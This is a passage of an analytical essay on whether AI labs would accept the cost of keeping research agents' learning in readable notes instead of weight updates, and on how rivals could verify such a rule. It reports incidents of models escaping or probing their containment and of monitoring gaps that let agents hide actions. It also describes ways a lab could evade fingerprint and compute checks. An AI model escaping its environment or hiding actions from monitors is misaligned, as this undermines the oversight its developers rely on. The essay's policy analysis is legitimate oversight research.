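| Safety training after reasoning training | Reasoning accuracy and helpfulness | Better examples raised accuracy by 21.2% and 30.2% over ordinary safety training | Developers of reasoning models, and users, especially outside English |
| Classifiers that screen conversations | Inference compute and a few harmless requests | 23.7% more compute in 2025; by 2026, 3.5% of the previous generation's overhead | Anthropic |
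| Answers that a weaker model can check | Accuracy | 60% against 80% in 2024; 56.9% against 57.0% in 2026 with a separate translator | Researchers, in experiments |
| Most weights fixed at zero | Compute | Far more than an ordinary model of the same ability | OpenAI, in small research models |
| Learning from the agent's own work stays in readable text | Research performance, compute or time | On search tasks, from about 84% less compute to twice as many experiments; unknown for long research | Nobody under a rule; makers of coding agents with frozen models come close by choice |

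## Would a developer pay the price alone?

Makers of coding agents already come close to meeting the strict version of the readable-memory requirement, but they do so for their own reasons and can stop at any time. A laboratory that bound itself to the requirement would give up weight updates even where they worked better, while its rivals could keep using them. It would also get only part of the benefit, because safer research agents protect many people who will never be its customers. Its decision would therefore depend mostly on how much the laboratory itself gains from text memory.

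### What text memory is worth to its owner

When an agent keeps making the same mistake, an engineer can open its notes, find the line responsible and change it. Anthropic sells a feature called "dreaming" that does some of this automatically. It announced the feature in May, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic is letting Claude agents ‘dream’* (2026). Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* (2026) describes dreaming as a scheduled process that reviews an agent's past sessions and stored memories, extracts patterns and tidies the memory.

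Anthropic's *The components of agent memory* (2026), a research post from November, explains that this is done offline because an agent at work has to decide what is worth remembering before it knows what comes next. 杨's *Anthropic 揭秘 Claude 智能体记忆架构* (2026), a Chinese news report on the post, describes how Claude wrote down a building's position incorrectly while playing a video game, trusted the note, and kept falling into the same trap. The dreaming process compared the note with the raw log and corrected it, and Claude then got past that point.

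Rewriting notes damaged them in Zhang and colleagues' puzzle experiments. Checking each note against the raw log may have prevented that here, but a single case from a game is weak evidence.

杨 also reports that newer models keep better notes. In 10,000 steps of Pokémon Red, the older Claude Sonnet 3.7 wrote 413 memory files covering every battle, item and character. Many soon went out of date, and the model spent much of its effort searching them. It won one badge. Claude Fable 5 kept nine files of strategies, plans and tested rules, and won four badges. Claude Opus 5.5 finished the game. Newer models are also better players, so these results don't show how much the notes contributed. But if note-keeping does improve with each model, a developer can expect the legibility tax to fall without doing anything special.

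In the same report, Claude did better when it decided for itself what to save than when the experimenters gave it fixed criteria, and an instruction to record only failures reduced the benefit of memory. The readable-memory requirement would need some fixed criteria, such as always citing the runs behind a lesson, and these might also reduce performance.

Notes also carry over to the next model, as harnesses did in Ma and colleagues' tests, and they need no new training system. Samuel Knoche's *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* describes the alternative using Titans, a Google design in which part of the model updates its own weights as it reads. Titans has to compute those updates while answering, and store a second set of numbers as large as the memory itself to guide them. A start-up would find it much easier to have a standard model keep notes in files. This advantage matters less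 to a large laboratory, which already has training systems and people to run them.

Customers seem to like text memory, although most of the evidence comes from sellers. In *Memory and dreaming for self learning agents*, a repost of an Anthropic talk, the speaker says one customer reported that its internal agents made 90% fewer first-pass mistakes once they had memory. Even if the figure is right, it compares agents with and without memory, so it doesn't show whether text memory works better than weight updates.

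### How hard it would be to switch later

Text memory may become harder to give up over time. Once agents keep their lessons in files, engineers build search tools, permissions, review screens and ways for agents to share notes, all of which assume that lessons are text. A system that learned through weight updates would make many of these tools useless, so it would have to outperform text memory by enough to justify switching. Written reasoning may also be hard to replace. People find it useful to read, so a model that reasoned without words would need a clear advantage.

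The delay caused by switching from readable text to weight updates deters a laboratory only if the gain in speed is small. Suppose that switching sets research back by one month. If weight updates then made research 10% faster, the laboratory would recover the month in ten months. If they made it 2% faster, recovery would take more than four years, and the laboratory would probably not switch.

A laboratory can also keep all its files and tools and still train its agents on the logs. The requirement forbids that training, and a long habit of keeping notes does little to prevent it. Testing and serving the updated weights would still cost extra. So path dependence is a good reason to expect agents to keep writing notes, but a much weaker reason to expect their weights to stay frozen.

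### Companies that put experience into weights

Google uses the word "dreaming" to mean something quite different. Google Research's *The sleep framework*, a post of 27 October 2026, proposes a phase in which a model moves what it has recently learned into its long-term weights. Search Engine Journal's *Google’s Next Update Won’t Touch The Index, And Nobody Will Announce It* describes the steps. While the model is in use, it holds new information in fast, short-term components. During "sleep", it takes no input while the system unlocks sets of unused weights, trains them to reproduce what the short-term components held, and then clears those components for reuse. In the dreaming stage, the model generates practice examples that mix knowledge from different fields and is trained on those that pass a filter.

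Google reports that a model taught one unfamiliar language after another lost almost none of its skill in the earlier ones, while ordinary training and learning from context both led to forgetting. The other tests covered recall from texts of up to ten million tokens, learning facts from documents, and mathematics with a model of eight billion weights. None of them involved doing research, and the method is not yet a product. If it became one, it could fit the interval version of the rule fairly well, since reviewers could read the recent experience before each sleep.

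At least one start-up already sells weight updates based on use. Inc. Russia reports that Trajectory, a company with 18 employees, has raised $45 million at a valuation of $300 million. A customer takes an open model, connects Trajectory's platform to its applications and collects data on how well the model does its job. The platform then retrains the model automatically. Harvey and Rogo use it to teach models contract analysis and company valuation.

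Trajectory's founders compare a standard model to a brilliant graduate student starting a first job in an economy that pays more for thirty years of experience. The same argument supports weight updates in automated research, but investors' funding is evidence only that they expect the approach to work. The founders also say that people stay in control of the training, and they consider this safer than letting a model improve itself.

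Changing a model's weights may also come to take little computing power. The Rio Times' *Preprint Says AI Model Rewrote Own Weights* (2026) covers a November preprint in which an open model with 27 billion weights edited some of them directly, without training. The model worked on a single graphics chip for a few hours per session and could test itself up to 20 times before submitting an edit. The best edit raised its accuracy on 490 unseen mathematics problems from 57.2% to 63.8%.

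The other results were less impressive. In eight reported sessions, the model submitted three edits and withdrew the other five. One of the three gained only 0.5 points, which could be luck. Three smaller versions of the model made no edit or broke themselves. Each session started from the original weights, so the gains did not accumulate, whereas an automated researcher's lessons would have to. The researchers want a person to approve every model that has edited itself.

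Leaders of the large laboratories have spoken in favour of each approach. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that he was optimistic about models learning what they need from context, and that continual learning might prove unnecessary, although people at Anthropic were working on it. Knoche reports that Jeff Dean of Google has said the company could build Titans into future Gemini models. Anthropic's November post is consistent with Amodei's view. According to 机器之心's *会做梦的AI，记性反而更好？* (2026), another Chinese article on the post, Anthropic defines agent memory as what Claude learns from experience and keeps between sessions, excluding changes to the weights. But this definition doesn't show whether Anthropic uses its agents' logs to train its next model.

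### Pressure from open models

Anyone can download an open-weight model and retrain it, so a rule adopted by one laboratory would not bind people who use such models. According to *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?*, agents with unlimited weight updates will be publicly available once learning through weight updates is common. If they are much more capable than agents that learn through text, companies that would have preferred text-based learning may release weight-updating agents too.

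An open model whose weights are updated from experience starts behind a frozen frontier model in general ability, and it threatens a leading laboratory only if that experience makes up the difference. This could happen in reading contracts, where the job is narrow and a firm has thousands of examples to retrain on. AI research is broader, and an outside group would need enough compute to generate the experience. A second leading laboratory that updated its agents' weights would be a more serious rival than any open model, and it could do this in secret.

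### Agents the public never sees

According to the same post, companies are somewhat unlikely to release agents with unlimited, unreadable updates to the public, especially if readable memory is good enough for most office work. More plausibly, they would keep such agents inside the company and give access to a few trusted partners who work on hard research problems. Customers would get frequent snapshots of the internal agent, each tested before release and frozen afterwards. The post presents this scenario as uncertain, and it assumes that open models don't force companies to release more and that regulators don't object to a gap between internal and public systems.

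In that case a company could keep its public products readable and still use weight updates for automated research, which is the work the requirement is about. Weight updates would also be the more economical choice inside the laboratory. Knoche expects weight-based learning to be used first where a developer can compute an update offline and share it across many users. A laboratory's own research agents fit that description because they share a codebase and an employer.

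Suppose a laboratory runs 30,000 research agents, each calling the model every 30 seconds with 20,000 tokens of shared notes, for a total of 60,000 calls a minute. At a cached price of $0.20 per million tokens, rereading the notes costs $0.004 a call, or about $346,000 a day. A weight update that replaced the notes would pay for itself in about three days even if it cost $1 million. The laboratory's own computing costs less than the price it charges customers, and it would still need notes for anything learned since the last update. But even if rereading cost a quarter as much, the update would pay for itself in under twelve days. A single agent would take years to make that many calls.

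Laboratories already train models they don't plan to release. OpenAI has disclosed that in May and June 2026 it began reinforcement learning on several research models meant only for internal use. One of them later drove the July attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and the public got a detailed account of that model because of the attack.

In another post, OpenAI describes an internal model that can work towards a goal for a long time. During a test on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible, the model devised a new schedule for lowering the learning rate that led to a significant improvement. This is very close to what the agent in the forty-run example does. OpenAI also found that the model often kept looking for ways out of its closed environment where earlier models would have stopped.

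Outsiders would find it hard to check a public promise about research agents like these. In a pilot review earlier in 2026, the safety organisations METR and Redwood Research found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems. Agents could have used one of them to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). OpenAI said it had patched everything that affected its production safeguards, but the reviewers had not verified the fixes. Customers have little reason to reward a company for a promise about how its agents learn if the company can't always see what those agents are doing. So the rule would bring the smallest reputational benefit for internal research, where the legibility tax may be highest.

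### What developers have paid so far

No developer has faced this choice under a binding rule, but two of the largest have had to decide how much to give up for other safety measures.

In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out what safeguards it needs as its models become more capable. The earlier policy included a pledge to pause development if the safeguards were inadequate. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (February 2026) that the company dropped the pledge and would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

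Anthropic took on no burden here and removed one it might have faced later. A company could revise a self-imposed readable-memory requirement in the same way. The new condition also suggests how a company might set its limit. A laboratory with a three-month lead could run 10% slower for thirty months before an otherwise equal rival caught up, while one with no lead would fall behind immediately.

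OpenAI's policy is to keep automated graders away from a model's written reasoning during training. This is a longer-lasting sacrifice, though Baker and colleagues did not quantify the loss they expected. According to *OpenAI Just Admitted a Safety Process Went Wrong During Training*, a post in an online community and so a weak source, OpenAI disclosed that graders had accidentally scored the reasoning of several released GPT-5 models, against that policy. The company said it found no clear evidence of harm.

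A laboratory could break a promise about its agents' memory in the same way. Research logs are useful training data, and someone only has to include the wrong folder. The laboratory might notice only if it kept careful records of what went into each training run.

OpenAI's largest visible sacrifices came in the summer and autumn of 2026, after the attack on Hugging Face and early evidence that its next model, Astra, might be dangerously good at cyberattacks. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI's post of 18 August, reported a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on the latest models the company meant to release. Its largest planned training run was on hold for longer, until 28 August according to its later post *Path to Astra*. OpenAI had also stopped running frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use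 tools with internet access, and then reviewed these workloads one by one. It wrote that the new security standards had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research".

Some of the overhead was permanent. OpenAI began monitoring all reinforcement learning and evaluations that involve tools, for models at least as capable as its Sol model. Simple detectors read the model's internal activity at every token and pass anything suspicious to automated investigators that use more compute. OpenAI estimates the overhead at roughly 20% of the inference compute being monitored. If research agents used a fifth of a laboratory's research compute and the laboratory monitored all of them, the overhead would be 4% of its research compute.

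Another pause followed in September, when OpenAI stopped training its most capable models until 1 October after a research model exploited a configuration error to get limited internet access. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* describes the offline training environments the company built and the strong models it used to attack them in search of weaknesses. NDTV's *OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models Without Internet After Cyber Incidents* dates the incident to 2 September, while Press Trust of India dates it to 20 September, so the pause lasted at most 29 days and probably no more than 11.

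Anthropic also slowed down. In a 31 August post, *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, it said it had halted external cyber evaluations and paused its riskier reinforcement learning environments for several weeks.

These pauses show that a leading developer will give up weeks of work without a law that requires it. But it may be less willing to accept the legibility tax. The pauses followed real break-ins, and much of the money went on security that protects the company itself. They were also temporary, and staff could see what they were waiting for. The readable-memory requirement would slow the laboratory's work every day to guard against problems that might never happen, and the laboratory could not easily tell how much it was losing.

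The comparison could also underestimate the tax developers would accept. Before July 2026, few people would have expected OpenAI to stop training its best models twice in one year. If a false or dangerous lesson hidden in an agent's weights caused an incident of similar size, developers might suddenly accept a much higher tax on weight-based learning.

### How much one developer would probably bear

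The table converts a steady slowdown in research into time lost each year and compares it with the closest precedents, which are pauses that OpenAI accepted. Those pauses covered only some of its research, so treating them as a complete stop overstates the time lost.

| Steady slowdown | Time lost each year | Nearest precedent |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2.6 weeks | The two-week pause, repeated every year, or monitoring at about 4% of research compute |
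| 10% | 5.2 weeks | Both 2026 pauses at their longest, about six weeks, repeated every year |
| 30% | 15.6 weeks | None |

This record supports only a rough judgment. A leading developer acting alone would probably accept a steady slowdown of up to about 5% in its automated research, or a single delay of about a month. It might accept 10% for a year or so after a serious incident, or while it had a comfortable lead. It would probably abandon the rule if the slowdown were larger, or if it grew from month to month and a rival were visibly gaining. The limit is probably higher for public products, where the benefits of text memory already outweigh its drawbacks.

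The measured tax is zero or less on the mathematical search problems, but well over this limit on the task where a trained advisor halved the number of experiments. If experiments take up 80% of a laboratory's research compute, doubling them adds 80% to the compute budget, and nothing developers have done so far suggests that any would pay that alone. The interval version has a better chance than the strict one, because its main burden is a wait of fixed length, a kind of burden developers have already accepted.

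## What would let rivals pay it together?

A laboratory that alone follows the readable-memory rule bears the legibility tax and also falls behind its rivals. If its rivals followed the rule too, it would bear only the tax. A simple model with two developers can show when shared adoption would make the rule worthwhile.

### Two developers and one rule

Suppose that laboratories A and B are equally strong, and each decides whether to adopt the requirement for its research agents. Four amounts matter, in millions of dollars a year:

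- t is the legibility tax. A laboratory bears it even if its rival is slowed just as much, because its better models reach customers later and its agents use more compute.
- b is the private benefit of readable memory, such as notes that engineers can correct and pass on to the next model.
- l is what a laboratory loses if it adopts alone and its rival outpaces it. The rival gains the same amount.
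- r is what each laboratory gains when one of them adopts and so lowers the risk of an accident that would hurt both.

Compared with a world in which neither adopts, A gets b + r − t − l by adopting alone. If B has already adopted, A gets b + 2r − t by joining and l + r by staying out. The difference is again b + r − t − l, so A adopts, whatever B does, only if

$$b + r > t + l$$

Both laboratories are better off with the rule than without it if

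$$b + 2r > t$$

The table sets b at 20 and r at 25. It assumes that l is 1.2 times the tax, because a higher tax leaves a lone adopter further behind.

| Tax | A's result if only A adopts | A's result if both adopt | A's result if only B adopts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | +23 | +60 | +37 |
| 50 | −65 | +20 | +85 |
| 80 | −131 | −10 | +121 |

Adopting the requirement is worthwhile for each laboratory on its own if the tax is below about 20. Between 20 and 70 it is worthwhile only if both laboratories adopt it, and above 70 it is never worthwhile. Makers of coding agents that keep text memory by choice are in the top row. Nobody knows which row applies to a year of automated research.

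In the middle row, neither laboratory would keep a promise that nothing enforces. Once B has adopted the requirement, A gets 85 by going back to weight updates and 20 by complying, and B faces the same choice. Both therefore go back to weight updates and get zero, although each would have got 20 if both had complied.

The temptation to defect is weaker if one laboratory's unreadable agents are enough to cause the accident, because the first adoption then removes little risk and the second removes most of it. Suppose the tax is 50, the first adoption is worth 5 to each laboratory, and the second is worth 95. If both adopt, each gets 70. A laboratory that defects while the other adopts gets 65, so neither defects. But neither wants to go first, because a lone adopter would lose 85. These laboratories need only be confident that the other will adopt, whereas those in the middle row need a way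 to punish cheating.

The obvious punishment for cheating is for the other laboratory to abandon the rule too. Suppose the agreement in the middle row would last two years. Complying brings A 40 in total, while cheating brings 85 a year until B finds out and nothing afterwards. A gains more by cheating if B takes more than about five and a half months to find out. The true threshold is shorter, because A would keep the head start it had gained. Monitoring also has to be inexpensive. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), a study of restraint between countries, concludes that voluntary cooperation fails once monitoring costs more than one side gains from cooperating, which is 20 a year in this example.

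### What published race models assume

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016) models several teams racing to build the first very powerful AI, where each team can finish sooner by skimping on safety. In the model, having more teams or more enmity between them can increase the danger, and the risk also rises as the teams know more about each other. The last finding seems to count against disclosure. However, the teams choose their level of safety only once, so none of them can respond when another cuts corners.

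In the model of Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, even a huge danger deters nobody. Two players each decide whether to deploy artificial general intelligence first, at a cost I. With probability π the system is safe and has a value V, of which the slower player gets a share S. Otherwise a disaster costs each player D. The leader and the follower can expect

$$L = (1-S)\pi V - (1-\pi)D - I, \qquad F = S\pi V - (1-\pi)D$$

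The disaster term is the same whether a player leads or follows, so it cancels when the player compares the two. A player deploys as soon as V exceeds I/((1 − 2S)π). With I = 10, S = 0.1 and π = 0.5, that threshold is V = 25, whether D is 100 or 100,000. Yet with D at 100, deployment has a negative expected value until V reaches 133.

Tan assumes that holding back removes no risk, because the rival will deploy an equally dangerous system anyway. In the two-developer model, this means r is zero. That assumption may fit the last days of a race better than a choice about research methods made years earlier. Tan contrasts the result with a 2025 paper by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, in which the players choose before the race begins and mutual restraint is stable if the danger outweighs the advantage of going first. One of Tan's remedies is to share the winner's prize, which would reduce l.

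Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, estimates how much restraint by one laboratory achieves. In the model, three laboratories each choose what share of their compute to spend on making AI more capable. The inputs come from a scenario in which racing at full speed takes 18 months to reach AI that surpasses top human experts and carries a 75% chance of catastrophe. If all three followed the common rule that is best for them, this would take 69 months and the risk would fall to 6%. If one laboratory slowed to that pace alone, the other two would reduce the share they spend this way only from 50% to 35%. The risk would then fall to 57%, achieving about 27% of the reduction under the common rule.

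Gan's common rule nearly stops capability research, so the 27% can't be applied to a much milder rule about memory. The catastrophe figures are also assumptions, and at a 25% chance of catastrophe the gap between racing and the common rule shrinks from 69 points to 21. Two other results apply to the readable-memory requirement. When safety research becomes more productive, the laboratories race faster, which cancels 26–34% of the gain, so r could be smaller than it looks. More rivals also make each laboratory less willing to wait. Similarly, in the two-developer model, if a third laboratory stayed outside the agreement and took 30 a year from each adopter, the gain of 20 in the middle row would become a loss of 10.

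*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) derives three cases much like those above. In the model, two firms choose at every moment how fast to advance their capabilities, while safety knowledge advances at a fixed fraction g of top speed. Once the leading firm's capability exceeds safety knowledge, both firms risk a disaster that would end their profits. A firm's profit grows at rate α with its own capability and shrinks at rate β with its rival's. Let λ summarise the disaster risk when both firms race.

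| Disaster risk | Stable outcome |
|---|---|
| λ below (1 − g)(α − β) | Racing |
| λ between the two limits | Either racing or pacing |
| λ above (1 − g)α | Pacing |

The middle band is (1 − g)β wide, so it exists only because each firm's progress hurts the other. Pacing can last there because each firm expects that if it cheats, its rival will race.

Fudenberg and Koh then let firms hide their internal models for a fixed time before deployment. In the middle band, pacing survives only if this lag is short. With a constant risk and some of the paper's illustrative values (α = 2, β = 1, g = 0.5 and a discount rate of 3), the longest lag that still sustains pacing is about 0.61 units of time at λ = 0.9, but only 0.09 at λ = 0.6. Secrecy does the most damage to an agreement when the danger seems moderate. The readable-memory requirement is especially vulnerable to secrecy because it covers research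 agents that a company may never release.

People may also abandon caution for reasons these models leave out. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants played companies that chose between safe and unsafe development in each round. For two players who never change their choice, only unsafe development is stable when the maximum risk is below 51.5%, only safe development is stable above 92.1%, and both are stable in between. Participants who fell behind chose the unsafe option more often. In this game a disaster wipes out only the company that took the risk, the opposite of Tan's assumption. If laboratories behave similarly, the one trailing would probably drop the rule first.

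### What a rival could check

B needs to learn within a few months whether A has gone back to training agents on their own work. The table lists five ways to check.

| Check | What it could reveal | What it would miss | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published policies | What a laboratory has promised | Whether it keeps the promise | Laboratories publish safety policies; a rule on agents' memory would be an addition |
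| Outside evaluators inside laboratories | Notes, logs and training records | Systems the staff don't show them | Pilots exist, with limited access |
| Records of training compute | Large training runs | Small updates, and the data used | Usage records exist; monitoring by chips is a proposal |
| Fingerprints of weights | Any change to a registered model | Other models running beside it | Routine for software files; a proposal for research agents |
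| Samples of memory files | Whether notes explain decisions | Lessons kept elsewhere | A proposal |

Evaluators inside a laboratory could carry out most of the other checks. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) describes a pilot in which developers gave METR access to internal models and their raw reasoning. Anthropic said in October that it would generally try to share details of a model's architecture with evaluators when those details matter for judging risk, but it warned about leaks. Leaks of agents' notes would be an even greater concern, because the notes might contain a laboratory's best unpublished ideas. An evaluator could tell rivals only whether the laboratory had complied.

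A fingerprint is a short string of characters that a program computes from all of a model's weights. If even one weight changes, the string almost certainly changes. Under the interval version of the requirement, an evaluator could record the fingerprint at each review and recompute it at random times on the machines that run the agents. The fingerprint should stay the same until the next review. Under the loosest version, fingerprints would be useless because the weights may change at any time.

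A fingerprint exposes even the smallest change to a registered model, so a laboratory that wanted to cheat would leave that model alone. It could train a small adviser to suggest experiments to the frozen agents. An adviser like this halved the number of experiments on one of Yan and colleagues' tasks. An evaluator who fingerprinted only the large model would miss the adviser.

Compute records would probably miss it too. Gan (2026) notes in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* that chip monitoring can verify rules on large training runs, and that cloud providers can tell whether a job is training a model or running one. But one run of TTT-Discover, which updates a model during a search, cost about $500. The 30,000 agents in an earlier example would spend roughly $346,000 a day on rereading their notes, nearly 700 times as much. Laboratories also train new models all the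 time for permitted reasons, and a forbidden run would differ from those only in its data, which compute records don't show.

Samples of memory files help if the evaluator can also replay a day's decisions with the registered model and that day's notes. If the agent's logged choices often differ from the model's, something other than the notes may have guided them. If 2% of 30,000 agents secretly ran on updated weights, a random sample of 150 would have about a 95% chance of including at least one, but if only one agent did, the chance would be 0.5%. That one agent could still matter, because a well-trained adviser could influence all the others.

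Training a successor on frozen agents' logs is even harder to detect, because an evaluator would have to inspect the new model's training data. The evaluator could plant distinctive sentences in the logs and test whether later models complete them, but rewriting the logs before training would remove most of these markers.

### The precedent of readable reasoning

Researchers at rival developers have already tried to protect a shared safety feature that each company might gain by giving up. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) recommends that developers test how well overseers can monitor their models' written reasoning, publish the results and consider them when deciding what to train and release. If monitoring became harder during training, for example, a developer might go back to an earlier version of the model. The paper's contributors came from OpenAI,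 Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and several safety organisations, and wrote as individuals.

Korbak and colleagues distinguish reasoning that a model has to write down from reasoning that it merely tends to write down. A standard model can't carry out a long series of steps without writing intermediate results, so on hard tasks some of its thinking must appear as text. On easier tasks it may write out its thoughts only from habit, which further training could change. The same distinction applies to memory. An agent whose weights are frozen has to record a lesson to keep it, but one that also learns through weight updates can keep it without a note. If a laboratory let its agents both take notes and learn through weight updates, the notes might gradually record less of what the agents had learned.

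The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, turned similar ideas into recommended norms in its *Issue Brief* (January 2026). Under these norms, developers should prefer, "all else equal", models that need written reasoning for long chains of thought, and should avoid training that reasoning to look nice. The brief adds that other considerations may override several of its recommendations, so a company can depart from a norm without clearly breaking it.

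The norms faced a test in September. Davies and Bearman quote OpenAI's safety report on GPT-6 Astra, which describes "a substantial decrease in chain-of-thought monitorability" compared with earlier models. OpenAI released the model anyway, although several of its researchers had co-written the 2025 paper. Google DeepMind also reported that Gemini 4 Argon was harder to monitor than its past models, though Argon's reasoning remained legible. Davies and Bearman conclude that reputational pressure may not be enough. Disclosure still had some value, because outsiders learned of the decline from the developers.

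Davies and Bearman want developers to report five indicators regularly:

1. Whether qualified outsiders can see the raw reasoning and the relevant details of the model's architecture.
2. How easily a person can read the reasoning.
3. Whether it reflects how the model reached its answer.
4. How much harmful behaviour escapes the monitor.
5. How much better a monitor does with the reasoning than with the model's actions alone.

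One paper argues that shared reporting would reassure each developer that its competitors were also accepting the drawbacks of keeping reasoning readable. Its audit of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind rates all three as fully reporting the fifth of five indicators and only partly reporting the other four. Outsiders can't easily compare the companies' results because each company uses different tests.

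Developers could report similar indicators for agents' memory, such as how often an agent's decisions change when its notes are removed and how many deliberately planted bad lessons their reviewers catch. Evaluators would need access to the notes and to the fingerprints of the weights. Reporting these figures would let rivals see which companies were freezing their agents and what overseers gained from it, without requiring any company to do so. That could be enough where neither laboratory wants to go first.

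### Pacing pledges, the accord and the law

Leading developers came closer to agreeing on joint restraint in September 2026, when Amodei called for a slower pace so that safety research and institutions could catch up. Fudenberg and Koh recount that Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk soon voiced support. More than 1,300 computer scientists signed an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to control the pace of development. Critics warned that government intervention could mainly protect the established firms.

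One part of Amodei's plan would help with verification. ANI, an Indian news agency, reported in *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (September 2026) that Anthropic had committed to embedding outside evaluators and that Altman had pledged OpenAI would do the same. Such evaluators could check notes and fingerprints if the companies gave them access. The pledge, as reported, doesn't limit how agents learn.

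The White House Accord on Super Intelligence followed on 29 September, signed by Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. According to Gan, each company agrees to have internal controls on its models' capabilities and alignment, a team that makes sure they work, an independent external auditor and an independent board committee. The accord is voluntary, sets no penalties and doesn't limit how fast laboratories develop AI.

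None of the four layers, as Gan describes them, concerns where an agent keeps what it learns. A company could still include changes to its agents' weights in its internal controls, and the auditor could then verify them. But the accord doesn't require companies to publish audit results, so rivals might never see them. The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards, and those meetings would be a natural place to negotiate a common rule on memory.

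Competition law could complicate such a negotiation because rivals would be agreeing not to use a productive research method. Gan notes that the accord's meetings may already raise antitrust concerns. US Department of Justice guidance applies a "rule of reason" to qualifying joint ventures and standard-setting, weighing the benefits of cooperation against the harm to competition. A safety standard for research agents should be easier to defend than an agreement on prices. Gan doesn't claim that an antitrust exemption would be harmless.

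Whether an AI statute applies to agents' memory depends largely on which models and changes it covers. A law that takes effect only when a company releases a model would not cover agents that stay inside the laboratory. A law that covers internal use could require a company to assess the risks of agents that retrain on their own work, but still let it choose between notes and weight updates. The accord's signatories write that it may make sense to turn its steps into law over time. That would make the four layers binding, but it would not require readable memory unless lawmakers also made the auditor confirm that research agents' weights had changed only at approved reviews.
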